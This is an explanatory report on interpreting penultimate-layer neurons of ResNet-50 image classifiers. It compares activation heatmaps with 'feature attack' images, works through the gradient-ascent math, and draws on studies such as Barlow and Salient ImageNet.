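# Feature attack images as a complement to heatmaps for explaining neurons in image classifiers

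## Neurons, activations and the ways of picturing them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "goldfish" or "purse", to a photograph. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. These layers contain thousands of neurons, units that each output a single number for an image. A feature attack is a technique for finding out what one neuron responds to by altering a real photograph's pixels step by step to raise that neuron's output. If it works, the altered picture clearly shows the pattern the neuron responds to. Researchers use feature attacks alongside heatmaps, colored overlays that mark the regions of a photograph where the neuron responds most.

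The work usually begins with a neuron whose function is unknown. An engineer can run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, but those photographs tend to have several things in common. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows a neuron whose most activating photographs contain sky, water and ground, and one cannot tell from the photographs alone which of these it responds to.

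A classifier can come to depend on things that merely accompany an object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a neuron that probably responds to mountains. It helps the network recognize volcanoes and valleys, which is reasonable, but it also helps with skis and marmots, and that help is missing when a marmot is on a lawn.

### The last steps of a ResNet-50

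The main papers on feature attacks all use the ResNet-50 architecture. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced this 50-layer network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The layers turn these into grids of other numbers, which become coarser and more numerous through the network. The first layer produces 64 grids of 112 by 112 values, and the last block of layers produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7. Each cell in these final grids holds a number for one region of the image, and the 49 cells of a grid together cover the whole image. None of these numbers is negative, because the block ends by replacing every negative value with zero.

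The network then averages each grid. For grid j,

aⱼ = (sum of the 49 values in grid j) / 49

This average is the output of neuron j, and its value for a particular image is the neuron's activation. The 2,048 neurons, one for each grid, form the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. In this report, "neuron" means one of these unless another layer is named. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls them "neural features", and other authors call the whole list of 2,048 activations the network's "representation" of the image.

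Averaging the grid discards information. A grid with 49 in one cell and zero everywhere else gives an activation of 1, and so does a grid with 1 in every cell. The activation therefore doesn't show whether the neuron responded strongly to one small patch or faintly to the entire scene, or where the response came from. Heatmaps start from the grid because it keeps this information.

One more layer turns the 2,048 activations into 1,000 class scores. The score for class i is a weighted sum,

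zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

where bᵢ is a constant and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects neuron j to class i. A final operation, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. As Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, put it, one can view the whole network as a linear classifier that acts on the penultimate layer.

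The penultimate layer is a good place to look because a neuron's contribution to a class score is just its weight times its activation, whereas neurons in earlier layers affect the score through further nonlinear steps. Each neuron has a separate weight for every class, so a neuron that detects mountains can count toward both "volcano" and "marmot". Someone who knew what each neuron detects could tell, at least roughly, what a given class score is based on.

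The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a neuron detects anything we have a name for, though. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found a neuron in an intermediate layer of another classifier, GoogLeNet, that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. They took such cases as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. We can find out how often a neuron stands for one recognizable thing only by inspecting neurons, which requires pictures.

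### Photographs, heatmaps and optimized images

There are three common ways to picture a neuron. The most activating photographs are the real images that make it respond most. A heatmap shows where in one of those images the response comes from. An optimized image, such as a feature attack, shows how the pixels would have to change for the neuron to respond more.

The most activating photographs are simple to find. One computes the neuron's activation for every image in a collection, sorts the images by it and keeps the top few. Singla, Nushi and colleagues keep six, while Singla and Feizi keep five and choose them only from images that the network assigns to the class under study. This restriction suits their aim of finding out what the neuron contributes to that class. The drawback is that five photographs the network labels as marmots will mostly have a marmot in common, in addition to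 whatever the neuron responds to.

The method uses genuine pictures, so there is no question of whether some computation introduced what they show. The pictures are also varied. Olah and colleagues point out that images further down the ranking show what excites a neuron moderately or hardly at all, whereas optimization usually gives only an extreme case.

Its weakness is the one in the sky, water and ground example. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) had already described it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. It is unclear how many images to keep for each neuron and how to work out what they share. Perhaps only a part of each image contributes to the high activation, and that part is hard to find by looking. A larger collection does not necessarily help, because if every photograph with this kind of ground also has water and sky in it, sorting the images will not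 separate them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) similarly argue in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that real images cover only some of what a neuron can respond to, and that a set of strong examples need not add up to a coherent account of it.

A heatmap resolves this case because the red region falls on the ground. It narrows down the location, which is enough when the candidate features lie in different parts of the picture. When they overlap, one has to change the picture and see how the neuron's activation changes.

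### Changing pixels to raise an activation

After training, the network's weights are fixed, so a neuron's activation depends only on the 150,528 pixel values. Each value has a rate at which the activation changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay the same. If adding 0.01 to a pixel's red value raises the activation by 0.0002, the rate for that value is 0.02. A negative rate means that lowering the value slightly would raise the activation. The list of all 150,528 rates is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. A computer can obtain it in one backward pass through the network, with little more computation than the activation itself requires.

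The gradient gives the best direction in which to change the image. For a small change, the rise in activation is approximately the sum, over all pixel values, of the rate times the change in that value. Among all small changes of the same overall size, the one proportional to the gradient yields the largest rise. Gradient ascent consists in making that change, computing the gradient again for the new image, and repeating:

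x ← x + η ∇aⱼ(x)

Here x is the image, ∇aⱼ(x) is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step length. The step has to be repeated because the gradient is accurate only near the current image and changes as the image changes. Training a network also uses gradient steps, but they change the weights instead of the images.

Gradient ascent climbs to a peak near its starting point, and there may be higher peaks elsewhere, so the choice of starting image, or seed image, can affect the result. If the seed is random noise, everything visible at the end is a product of the optimization. A feature attack starts from a photograph, so the viewer can compare the altered version with the original.

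### From activation maximization to the feature attack

The idea of optimizing the image goes back to Erhan and colleagues. Having listed the troubles with top-ranked images, they remarked that they had "restricted ourselves needlessly" to pictures that already existed. Why not search among all possible images? They called the search activation maximization and wrote it as

x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

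The image x* is the one that gives the highest activation h for unit i of layer j, with the network's parameters θ fixed, among all images of a given overall magnitude ρ. A neuron in the first layer outputs little more than a weighted sum of the pixel values, so if the magnitude were not fixed, scaling up a favorable image would increase that sum without limit and there would be no maximum. With the magnitude fixed, the best image for such a neuron is a copy of its weights, scaled to that magnitude.

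They tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 by 12 pixels. Starting from random pixels, they took gradient steps until the activation had almost stopped rising, and rescaled the image after every step. They ran the search from nine random images to see how much the starting point mattered. Most led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a neuron three layers deep could easily have had many unrelated peaks.

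That result did not fully carry over to larger networks. For a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to balls, Olah and colleagues got several kinds of ball when they rewarded the optimization for producing varied images. A single optimized image can therefore be accurate but show only part of what a neuron responds to.

The greater obstacle was that the images were hard to read. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, added new forms of regularization, which are extra rules that keep the optimization to more natural images, because earlier versions had given less recognizable results. Two years later, Olah and colleagues described how, without such rules, the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns that look like nothing but still make the network respond strongly. According to them, most of the notable papers on the subject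 proposed a new regularizer as one of their main points.

Their article also drew a distinction that later work has kept. Feature visualization generates images to show what a neuron or another part of a network responds to, while attribution identifies which part of a given image is responsible for the response. Under this distinction, a heatmap is a form of attribution, and a feature attack is feature visualization that starts from a photograph.

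Engstrom and colleagues used adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images deliberately perturbed to cause errors, and maximized single neurons of the penultimate layer without regularization. For a given neuron, this produced the same kind of recognizable pattern whether the optimization started from different photographs or from noise. The pattern also appeared in the unaltered test photographs that activated the neuron most, which is important because it ties the optimized images to real ones. By starting from a photograph and stopping early, they could also add a feature such as stripes while keeping the photograph's content.

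Singla, Nushi and colleagues turned this into Barlow, a tool for people who debug classifiers. Barlow shows the photographs that most activate a neuron, their heatmaps, and versions of the same photographs optimized to raise the neuron's activation. They called these optimized versions feature attacks, and Singla and Feizi used the same name and the same three kinds of picture in their work on ImageNet.

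The older form of activation maximization is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi apply a regularized version to convolutional ResNets and to vision transformers, a newer family of networks. But Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that simple activation maximization was not enough to give visual insight into networks for medical images, where accuracy could rise while the pictures became harder to interpret.

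### Why it is called an attack

The word "attack" comes from research on the security of classifiers. A standard network, one that has had no adversarial training, is easily made to mislabel a photograph by changes too small for anyone to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, and making one is an adversarial attack. A typical attack picks a wrong class, computes the gradient of that class's score with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixel values in the gradient's direction while keeping the total change under some limit. A feature attack uses the activation of a neuron in place of the class score.

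Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* notes that feature visualization and adversarial examples are related, since both maximize the activation of a unit, and gives the starting image as one difference. An adversarial attack has to start from the photograph it is meant to corrupt. A feature attack also starts from a photograph, so this difference does not apply to it.

The structure of the last layer shows how close the two computations are. Because a class score is a weighted sum of activations, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the neurons' gradients:

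∇zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ∇aⱼ

An attack on the score for "marmot" pushes the activations of all 2,048 neurons at once, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. A feature attack targets only one neuron's activation. It also avoids a problem with class probabilities. Olah and colleagues observe that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to lower the scores of other classes, which reveals little about the class itself. A neuron's activation doesn't depend on those scores, so it rises only when the image contains more of what the neuron responds to, whether or not a person would recognize it.

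An attacker, however, wants a change that nobody can see, while a feature attack is useful only if people can see the change and say what it is. Singla, Nushi and colleagues found that maximizing a neuron in a standard network tends to produce noise and changes invisible to the eye. They therefore took their neurons from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, even when the classifier they wanted to debug was a standard one.

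## What a heatmap of a neuron shows and what it leaves open

A neuron's heatmap starts from the 7 by 7 grid that the network averages to obtain the neuron's activation. Singla and colleagues, in Barlow, and Singla and Feizi compute it in the same way. They first rescale the grid so that its values run from 0 to 1. If Gⱼ(p, q) is the value in row p and column q of neuron j's grid, one can write this as

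Mⱼ(p, q) = (Gⱼ(p, q) − min Gⱼ) / (max Gⱼ − min Gⱼ)

where min Gⱼ and max Gⱼ are the smallest and largest of the 49 values for this one photograph. If the smallest value is zero, the formula just divides every cell by the largest.

Singla and Feizi then enlarge the grid to the size of the image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and call the result a neural activation map. To turn it into a heatmap, they color its values on a standard scale from blue for 0 to red for 1 and add these colors to the photograph. The enlarged map has 50,176 pixels but still only 49 measurements. Enlarging usually blends neighboring cells, so the smooth outlines in a heatmap come from this blending, not from edges in the picture.

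Before the grid is rescaled and enlarged, it shows exactly how much each position contributes to the activation, because each cell contributes its value divided by 49. Suppose one cell holds 4.0, four of its neighbors hold 2.0 each and the other 44 cells hold zero. The values sum to 12, so the activation is 12/49, or about 0.245. The strongest cell contributes a third of it, and each of those neighbors contributes a sixth.

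Class scores can be split across cells in the same way. Neuron j adds wᵢⱼaⱼ to the score for class i, so each cell (p, q) adds wᵢⱼGⱼ(p, q)/49. Summing these contributions at each cell over all 2,048 neurons gives a map for the whole class, called a class activation map. Singla and colleagues adapted their heatmaps from this older technique.

### When the location is enough

In the sky, water and ground example, the heatmap can single out the ground because the three occupy separate parts of the picture, each large enough to fill several cells. Singla and Feizi also use a ground neuron as an example of when the heatmap is enough.

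A heatmap still gives only a rough answer. If it highlights the ground, the neuron could be responding to the texture of soil, a brownish color or a flat surface that stretches into the distance, because all of these appear in the same place. But someone who only wants to know whether a classifier relies on the object or the scenery doesn't need to know which.

Singla and Feizi also checked whether the heatmaps stay on the same thing in photographs that activate the neuron less. They took 160 neuron-class pairs for which workers on Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, had judged that the neuron responded to something other than the object. For each pair, they collected the 65 photographs of the class that activated the neuron most, and showed five workers the top five and bottom five with their heatmaps. In 152 pairs, most of the workers judged that both sets of heatmaps focused on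 the same visual attribute. This is good evidence of consistency, although the 65 photographs are the top 5% of their class, so even the bottom five activate the neuron fairly strongly. People can also agree that two sets of heatmaps mark the same thing without knowing which of its properties activates the neuron.

### What a red region can contain

The value of a cell depends on a larger area than the 32 by 32 pixels under it. The last layers of a ResNet-50 include filters that combine each cell with its eight neighbors. Neighboring cells there are 32 pixels apart, so each of these filters extends the area by 32 pixels on every side, beyond what earlier layers have added. Together, all the filters cover a window more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the image, so in principle any pixel can affect a cell near the middle. Pixels close to the patch usually matter most, but a patch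 of water beside a boat may be red in the heatmap partly because of the boat.

The grid is also coarse. Each cell is a seventh of the picture's width, so anything narrower shares its cell with whatever is beside or behind it. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the red region covers both a cougar and some wires, and in Barlow, a neuron's heatmaps mark a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs. Singla and colleagues concluded that activation maps alone do not narrow down what a neuron responds to.

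A finer grid would help with the wires, but it would not separate the properties of a single object. A ripe tomato is red, round and smooth in the same place. A neuron that responds to red things and a neuron that responds to round things could therefore have identical grids, and so identical heatmaps, for a photograph of a tomato. A photograph of a green apple would distinguish the two neurons, if the collection has one. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of attribution methods in general, that they show where the important features are but not which concepts the network uses.

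Some cues, such as a person's gender or race, have no location in an image. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss these cues because neither heatmaps nor feature attacks can make them visible.

### Two equally red maps

Rescaling each grid by its own largest value hides how strongly the neuron responded. Suppose the earlier grid, with one cell at 4.0 and four at 2.0, is the response to photograph A. The same neuron responds to photograph B with the same pattern at a twentieth of the strength, with one cell at 0.2 and four at 0.1. After rescaling, both grids have one cell at 1.0 and four at 0.5, so the two heatmaps are equally red, although the activation for B is only about 0.012.

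| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cell in the grid | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Activation | 0.245 | 0.012 |
| Largest cell after rescaling within the photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest cell after dividing by 5.0 for all photographs | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The opposite error happens when a neuron responds strongly everywhere. If the 49 values all lie between 3.0 and 4.0, the cells at 3.0 appear blue, even though each contributes three quarters as much as the reddest cell.

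*Feature Accentuation* (2024), which presents a method for amplifying features in photographs, describes both errors. In its example, a picture covered in bananas can get much the same heatmap as a picture with hardly anything banana-like in it. The paper proposes rescaling with values from a large set of natural images. In the table, 5.0 stands for the neuron's largest cell value across such a set. With a common scale, a map can be entirely red or entirely blue, which rescaling within each photograph rules out unless all 49 cells are equal.

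The problem is small for a neuron's five or six most activating photographs, since all of them activate it strongly. It matters more when an engineer picks a photograph for another reason, such as a misclassification, and asks which neurons responded to it. Every neuron whose activation varies across the grid will then have a red region, even if its activation is weak. Printing the activation next to each heatmap would reveal the weak ones.

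### Comparing heatmaps with labeled attributes

Measuring how well such heatmaps match what people would mark requires photographs in which someone has outlined the attributes. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 such photographs from ImageNet in ten classes, including dog, car and ship. Paid workers marked which of 18 attributes, such as wheels, beaks and floppy ears, each photograph shows, and then drew the region each attribute occupies.

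They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For a given class, they found the ten training photographs that most activated each neuron of the penultimate layer and made a heatmap of the neuron for each photograph. They kept the region where the heatmap reached at least half of its maximum and compared it with the workers' outline of an attribute. They scored the match by intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for regions that don't overlap. For each attribute, they selected the neuron with the highest average score over its ten photographs.

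Barlow uses Grad-CAM to make its heatmaps, which weights each grid by the average gradient of some output with respect to that grid and adds up the results. When the output is the activation of neuron j and the grids are the last ones in the network, this gradient is 1/49 for every cell of grid j and zero for all other grids. Grad-CAM then returns grid j divided by 49, and rescaling turns this back into the activation map. The measurements therefore also apply to Barlow's heatmaps.

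For floppy ears on dogs, the best match was neuron 1448, with an average overlap of 0.50. Picking the best of 2,048 neurons favors lucky matches, so Moayeri and colleagues also checked test photographs not used in the search. They report an average overlap above 0.5 on those photographs and similar results for wheels on cars.

An overlap of 0.5 is better than it may sound, because two regions of equal size with this overlap share two thirds of their area. Even careful people do not come near 1: on check questions, the workers' outlines had an average overlap of 0.745 with the reference outlines. An ear may also be only one or two cells wide, which makes a high overlap harder to reach.

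*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* reports two less encouraging findings in its appendices. The overlap was not strongly related to the activation, so a photograph that activates the neuron more does not necessarily have a better-placed heatmap. And when the search for the best neuron ignored the class, the heatmaps for the top photographs still looked reasonable, but the activations did not separate photographs that had the attribute from those that lacked it. Well-placed heatmaps on a neuron's top photographs therefore do not show that the neuron can detect the attribute. The appendix concludes that this kind of analysis requires filtering by class, which it says some authors consider normal practice anyway.

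The dataset has the same problem as the tomato example. For seven of the 18 attributes, including "hairy", "metallic" and "patterned", the labeled region is the whole object. If a cat is both hairy and patterned, the two regions are identical, so comparing regions can't show which attribute a neuron responds to.

### Which criticisms of saliency maps apply

A saliency map is any picture that marks the regions of an image that influenced a network's output. Many saliency methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and some of the best-known criticisms apply only to these methods. Their maps can be noisy, as Moayeri and colleagues note. A gradient also measures the effect of a small change to a pixel rather than the pixel's contribution to the current output. If a response has leveled off, the gradient for a pixel may be close to zero even though the response depends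 on that pixel. Some gradient methods also give almost the same picture after the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. These criticisms don't apply to the activation map, because it consists of numbers that the network computes in producing the activation.

Other criticisms do apply. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe enlarged heatmaps as an approximate way to show where a concept is. They are right, because the grid divides the activation exactly among 49 cells but not among pixels. They work with B-cos networks, whose special layers make it possible to write an activation as an exact sum of pixel contributions, which an ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't allow.

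*Feature Accentuation* lists confirmation bias as a further problem. An explanation that makes sense to a person may not reflect what happens inside the network. If a heatmap marks a dog's ears in red, few people would ask whether the neuron responds to their shape or their color, because ears seem a sensible thing for a dog classifier to use.

A heatmap also doesn't show how much the neuron's activation would change if the highlighted region looked different. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background of test photographs and measured how much accuracy various classifiers lost. The classifiers differed widely, with adversarially trained ResNets the least sensitive to the object relative to the background. Yet Grad-CAM maps for the classifiers' outputs overlapped with the objects to a similar extent on average, and Moayeri and colleagues concluded that saliency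 maps may give an incomplete picture of sensitivity. Those maps were for whole classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to single neurons. A neuron's map divides up the activation for the unaltered photograph, and since every cell draws on a wide area, altering the red region can change the other cells too.

### What people take from a heatmap

The viewer has to work out what in the red region matters. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how a viewer does this with a heatmap of a tench, a freshwater fish. The most prominent red region draws their attention, and they interpret it using what they know about heatmaps, the dataset and the network. Interpretations can vary. Singla and Feizi asked five workers whether a neuron for the class "ruffed grouse" focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and to give a reason. All five chose the main object, but two mentioned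 the bird's feathers, one its wing and one just the bird, while the fifth said only that all the red was within the object. These differences did not matter for the choice the workers had to make.

People also use heatmaps to answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes between asking why a classifier chose a label and asking why it chose that label over another. It also distinguishes questions about a specific class from questions about a broad group of classes. Users may misinterpret a heatmap that answers a different question from theirs. A neuron's heatmap answers none of these questions, because it concerns one neuron's response and not the choice of a label.

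Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether heatmaps make a network's concepts easier to understand. These concepts are activation patterns that a separate algorithm extracts, and they play much the same role here as neurons. They split 38 volunteers at random into ten groups. For each concept, one group saw the ten most activating photographs with heatmaps and another saw them without, and both rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. The heatmaps helped most with concepts from early layers, which gained about half a point on average. A few gained far more, including one for upward-facing curves (2.5 points) and one for backgrounds (3 points).

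These gains may be overstated, because the comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps, and low scores tend to rise on a second rating with or without maps. The volunteers also rated how interpretable a concept seemed, which doesn't show that they understood it correctly. Still, maps plausibly help most with curves and backgrounds, since people looking at ten whole photographs are unlikely to mention them.

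In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) tested whether people were right. They studied models that match images with text. A user types the name of an object, and a heatmap marks the matching region. The heatmap often marks a region even when the named object is absent. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, for example, the map for "sheep" marks the animals. This happens because the model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the lists for different words are never entirely unrelated. The map for "sheep" therefore contains a weakened copy of the map for "horse".

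In one study, 200 people looked at heatmaps for photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on, or that it was none of them. Their answers were more accurate for the five heatmap methods tested when the part that a word shares with related words was removed. So the usual maps had been misleading people even about which object the model was looking for.

A neuron's heatmap involves no words, so this kind of leakage can't occur in it. But rescaling the heatmap separately for each photograph has a similar effect, because it produces a red region even when the thing the neuron responds to is absent. The participants also had an easier task than someone studying a neuron. They chose between objects they could see, and a person can correctly answer "horse" without knowing whether the model responded to the mane, the brown color or the shape of the legs.

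## How a feature attack image is made and read

A feature attack changes the image to test which property of a heatmap's red region affects the neuron's activation. There are too many possible changes to try each one, so the attack uses the gradient to pick those that raise the activation most.

### The objective and the algorithm

Let x₀ be the seed image, written as a list of 150,528 values, and let δ be a list of changes, one for each value. The Euclidean length of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

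‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀₅₂₈²)

The aim is to find

δ* = arg max aⱼ(x₀ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Among changes of length at most ρ, δ* gives neuron j its highest activation, and the feature attack image is x₀ + δ*. The limit ρ, which Singla and Feizi describe as controlling how much the image may change, is called the radius because the permitted images form a ball of that radius around the seed. The constraint applies to the difference from a photograph, whereas in the activation maximization of Erhan and colleagues it fixed the magnitude of the image itself.

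A limit on Euclidean length restricts the total amount of change but not where the change occurs. Changing one value by 0.5 uses as much length as changing 25 values by 0.1 each, so the optimization can redraw a small patch completely and leave the rest unchanged. Adversarial attacks often instead cap the change to each value separately. With a cap of 0.1, the optimization could not turn a dark patch into a bright wire.

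No formula gives δ* directly. The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which is gradient ascent with a correction after every step to bring the image back within the limits. The version below follows the code in *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a guide to the `robustness` software library, which Engstrom and colleagues used for their optimized images.

1. Set x to the seed image x₀.
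2. Run x through the network to obtain the activation aⱼ(x).
3. Compute the gradient g = ∇aⱼ(x) with one backward pass.
4. Take a step of length η in the direction of the gradient: x ← x + η g/‖g‖.
5. If x is now farther than ρ from the seed, shorten the difference to length ρ: x ← x₀ + ρ (x − x₀)/‖x − x₀‖.
6. Set every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a fixed number of times and keep the last x.

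Step 4 divides the gradient by its length, so every step is equally long. The simplest form of gradient ascent skips this division. The length of the gradient can vary a lot between neurons and photographs, so without the division, a value of η that suits one neuron might hardly change the picture for another. However, because the steps don't get shorter near a peak, the image can overshoot the peak and then move back and forth around it.

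Step 5 is the projection that gives the method its name. Step 6, called clipping, limits every value to between 0 and 1 so that a screen can display the result. The seed's values are already in this range, so clipping a value moves it closer to the seed's and cannot push the image back outside the radius.

The robustness library uses the same loop to make ordinary adversarial examples by increasing the classification error. Users can replace the error with their own function, such as a neuron's activation.

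The loop can fail at the start. The last block of a ResNet-50 replaces negative values with zero. If a photograph's values for grid j are all well below zero before this replacement, all 49 cells become zero and stay at zero when the pixels change slightly. The gradient is then zero, so it gives no direction in which to change the pixels. Starting from the photographs that activate the neuron most avoids this problem. The library also has an option, fake_relu, that computes the gradient as if the replacement had not taken place.

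### An image with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two grayscale pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a neuron's activation is 2a − b. Both pixels start at 0.5, so the activation is 0.5.

The gradient is (2, −1), since a small increase in a raises the activation by twice that amount, and a small increase in b lowers it by an equal amount. Its length is √5, or about 2.24. A step of length 0.2 therefore changes a by 0.2 × 2/2.24, or about +0.18, and b by about −0.09. This gives a = 0.68, b = 0.41 and an activation of about 0.95. The table shows further steps of the same length, with no limit on the radius.

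| Steps taken | a | b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

In the third step, a would have reached 1.04, so clipping set it to 1. After that, only b could change, and after six steps the image was one white pixel beside one black pixel, which gives this neuron its highest possible activation. With a radius of 0.3, the ascent would have ended much earlier. The second step would have taken the image to a distance of 0.4, and the projection would have pulled it back to a = 0.77 and b = 0.37, where the activation is about 1.17.

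A sensitivity map, which colors each pixel by the size of its rate, would mark both pixels, a twice as strongly as b. It would not show that the neuron responds more when a is bright and b is dark. The attack image shows this because the attack has visibly brightened a and darkened b. The signs could be added to the map, but a person would then have to work out what picture all 150,528 of them form, which the attack image shows directly.

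The same applies to color. For the tomato in the previous section, a neuron for red things and a neuron for round things could have identical heatmaps. An attack on the neuron for red things should raise the red values and lower the green and blue ones, perhaps well beyond the tomato's edge, while an attack on the neuron for round things should produce more curved outlines of any color.

### What a radius of 500 allows

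Singla and colleagues made the attack images for Barlow with 500 steps. Singla and Feizi switched to 25 steps, each 40 times as large, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi kept this setting when they extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. All three studies used a radius of 500. The table compares these settings with an example from the robustness guide that searches for an image whose penultimate-layer activations match those of a given photograph.

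| | Singla and colleagues | Singla and Feizi | robustness example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Iterations | 500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Radius | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Values in the image | 150,528 | 150,528 | 3,072 |
| Largest distance between two images with values from 0 to 1 | 388 | 388 | 55 |

The last row follows from the definition of Euclidean length. Two images are farthest apart when every value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Their distance is then the square root of the number of values, or about 388 for 150,528 values. Most photographs are closer than that to every possible image. For example, no value in a uniform mid-gray image can change by more than 0.5, so no image is more than 194 away from it.

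If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 500 never has any effect, because clipping keeps the image closer than that. Neither description of the settings gives the pixel scale, but it is probably 0 to 1. The heatmap code that Singla and Feizi published adds colors on a scale from 0 to 1 directly to the photograph, which makes sense only if the photograph has the same scale. The results also don't fit the other common scale, 0 to 255. A change of length 500 spread evenly over the picture would then alter each value by about 1.3 levels, which nobody would notice, but the published attack images are plainly different from the photographs.

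The scale may not matter for the setting used in Barlow. If its steps have a fixed length, as in the robustness library, 500 steps of length 1 can move the image at most 500 from the seed on any scale. The library's own example also uses a radius far larger than its small images require. A very large radius seems to be a customary way to turn off the limit.

The amount of change then depends on the step size and the number of steps. The objective is in effect to find the most activating image of all, starting from a photograph. Parts of the photograph remain because the ascent started there and stopped after a fixed number of steps. Two attack images with a radius of 500 can still differ greatly in how much of the original they keep.

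The two step sizes also change the image by very different amounts, again assuming steps of fixed length and values from 0 to 1. A step of length 1, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.0026, or less than one level out of 255. A step of length 40, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.1, or 26 levels. If the gradient is concentrated on a tenth of the values, the longer step changes each of those by about 0.33. A single step of length 40 is more than ten times as long as the largest perturbation in the network's adversarial training, which had a length of 3.

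Large steps follow the gradient less closely, but they save time. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi examined 3,840 new pairs of a class and a neuron, with five photographs for each pair. At 25 steps per image, the resulting 19,200 attack images take 480,000 gradient computations, compared with 9.6 million at 500 steps.

### The monkey and the cougar

Suppose a neuron's most activating photographs all show monkeys, but the red region of the heatmap lies on the body in some and on the tail or face in others. Someone with only the heatmaps might conclude that the neuron responds to monkeys in general, or to fur, which covers most of these regions. If the limbs and tail become more prominent in the attack images, the neuron more likely responds to long, thin shapes such as limbs and tails than to the whole animal.

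This reading would also explain some of the scatter in the heatmaps. A monkey's arms and legs often lie across its body or close to its face, and the heatmap grid is too coarse to separate them. The attack works on individual pixels, so it doesn't have this problem.

Singla and Feizi give a real and simpler example, in which a cougar stands behind wires and the heatmap covers both. A neuron that responds to the animal would be a sensible basis for the label "cougar", but one that responds to the wires would be detecting an enclosure. The wires are stronger in the attack image, and Singla and Feizi conclude that the neuron focuses on the wires rather than the cougar.

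The attack could change any pixel in the picture. If more fur or a clearer face had been the quickest way to raise the activation, the attack image would probably show those changes.

The attack image is indirect evidence about the original photograph because it shows that adding wires raises the activation, but not how much of the original activation came from the wires already there. Similarly, the attack in the two-pixel example shows what raises the neuron's activation but does not explain the initial activation of 0.5. Measuring the wires' share would require painting them out and running the photograph through the network again.

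### Reading photographs, heatmaps and attacks together

Barlow shows photographs in the top row, heatmaps in the second, and attack images in the third. A fourth row shows randomly chosen photographs that the classifier got wrong. Singla and Feizi showed Mechanical Turk workers the first three kinds of picture, titling the heatmaps "highlighted visual attributes" and the attack images "amplified visual attributes".

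It makes sense to read from the top down, first listing as candidates everything that all or most of the photographs contain, then eliminating those that lie outside the red regions of the heatmaps. If only one candidate is left, as with the ground neuron, the attack images are hardly needed. Singla and Feizi similarly told their workers to use the heatmaps and turn to the attack images when the heatmaps were unclear. One reason for this order is that the photographs and heatmaps are based on real pictures, whereas an attack image shows a scene that never existed.

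When several candidates are left, each attack image should be compared with its original photograph to see what has become larger or sharper, changed color, or appeared where it was absent. A change that occurs in all the attack images, although the photographs differ in other ways, is more likely to reflect the neuron than a change in only one, which may have to do with that photograph. The last step is to check that the amplified pattern, in its ordinary form, is present in the red regions of the photographs. If it isn't, the pattern raises the neuron's activation but does not account for its response to these photographs.

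Neuron 1456 is an example with all four rows. The photographs show purses, and Singla and colleagues named the neuron "buckle" based on the pictures. They were studying the errors of a standard ResNet-50, which mislabeled 30.9% of the purses in the ImageNet training set. When neuron 1456's activation was below 0.3641, the model mislabeled 41.8% of purses, and this group contained 64% of all its errors on purses. The name lets people understand the activation rule as meaning that the classifier does worse on purses without a visible buckle.

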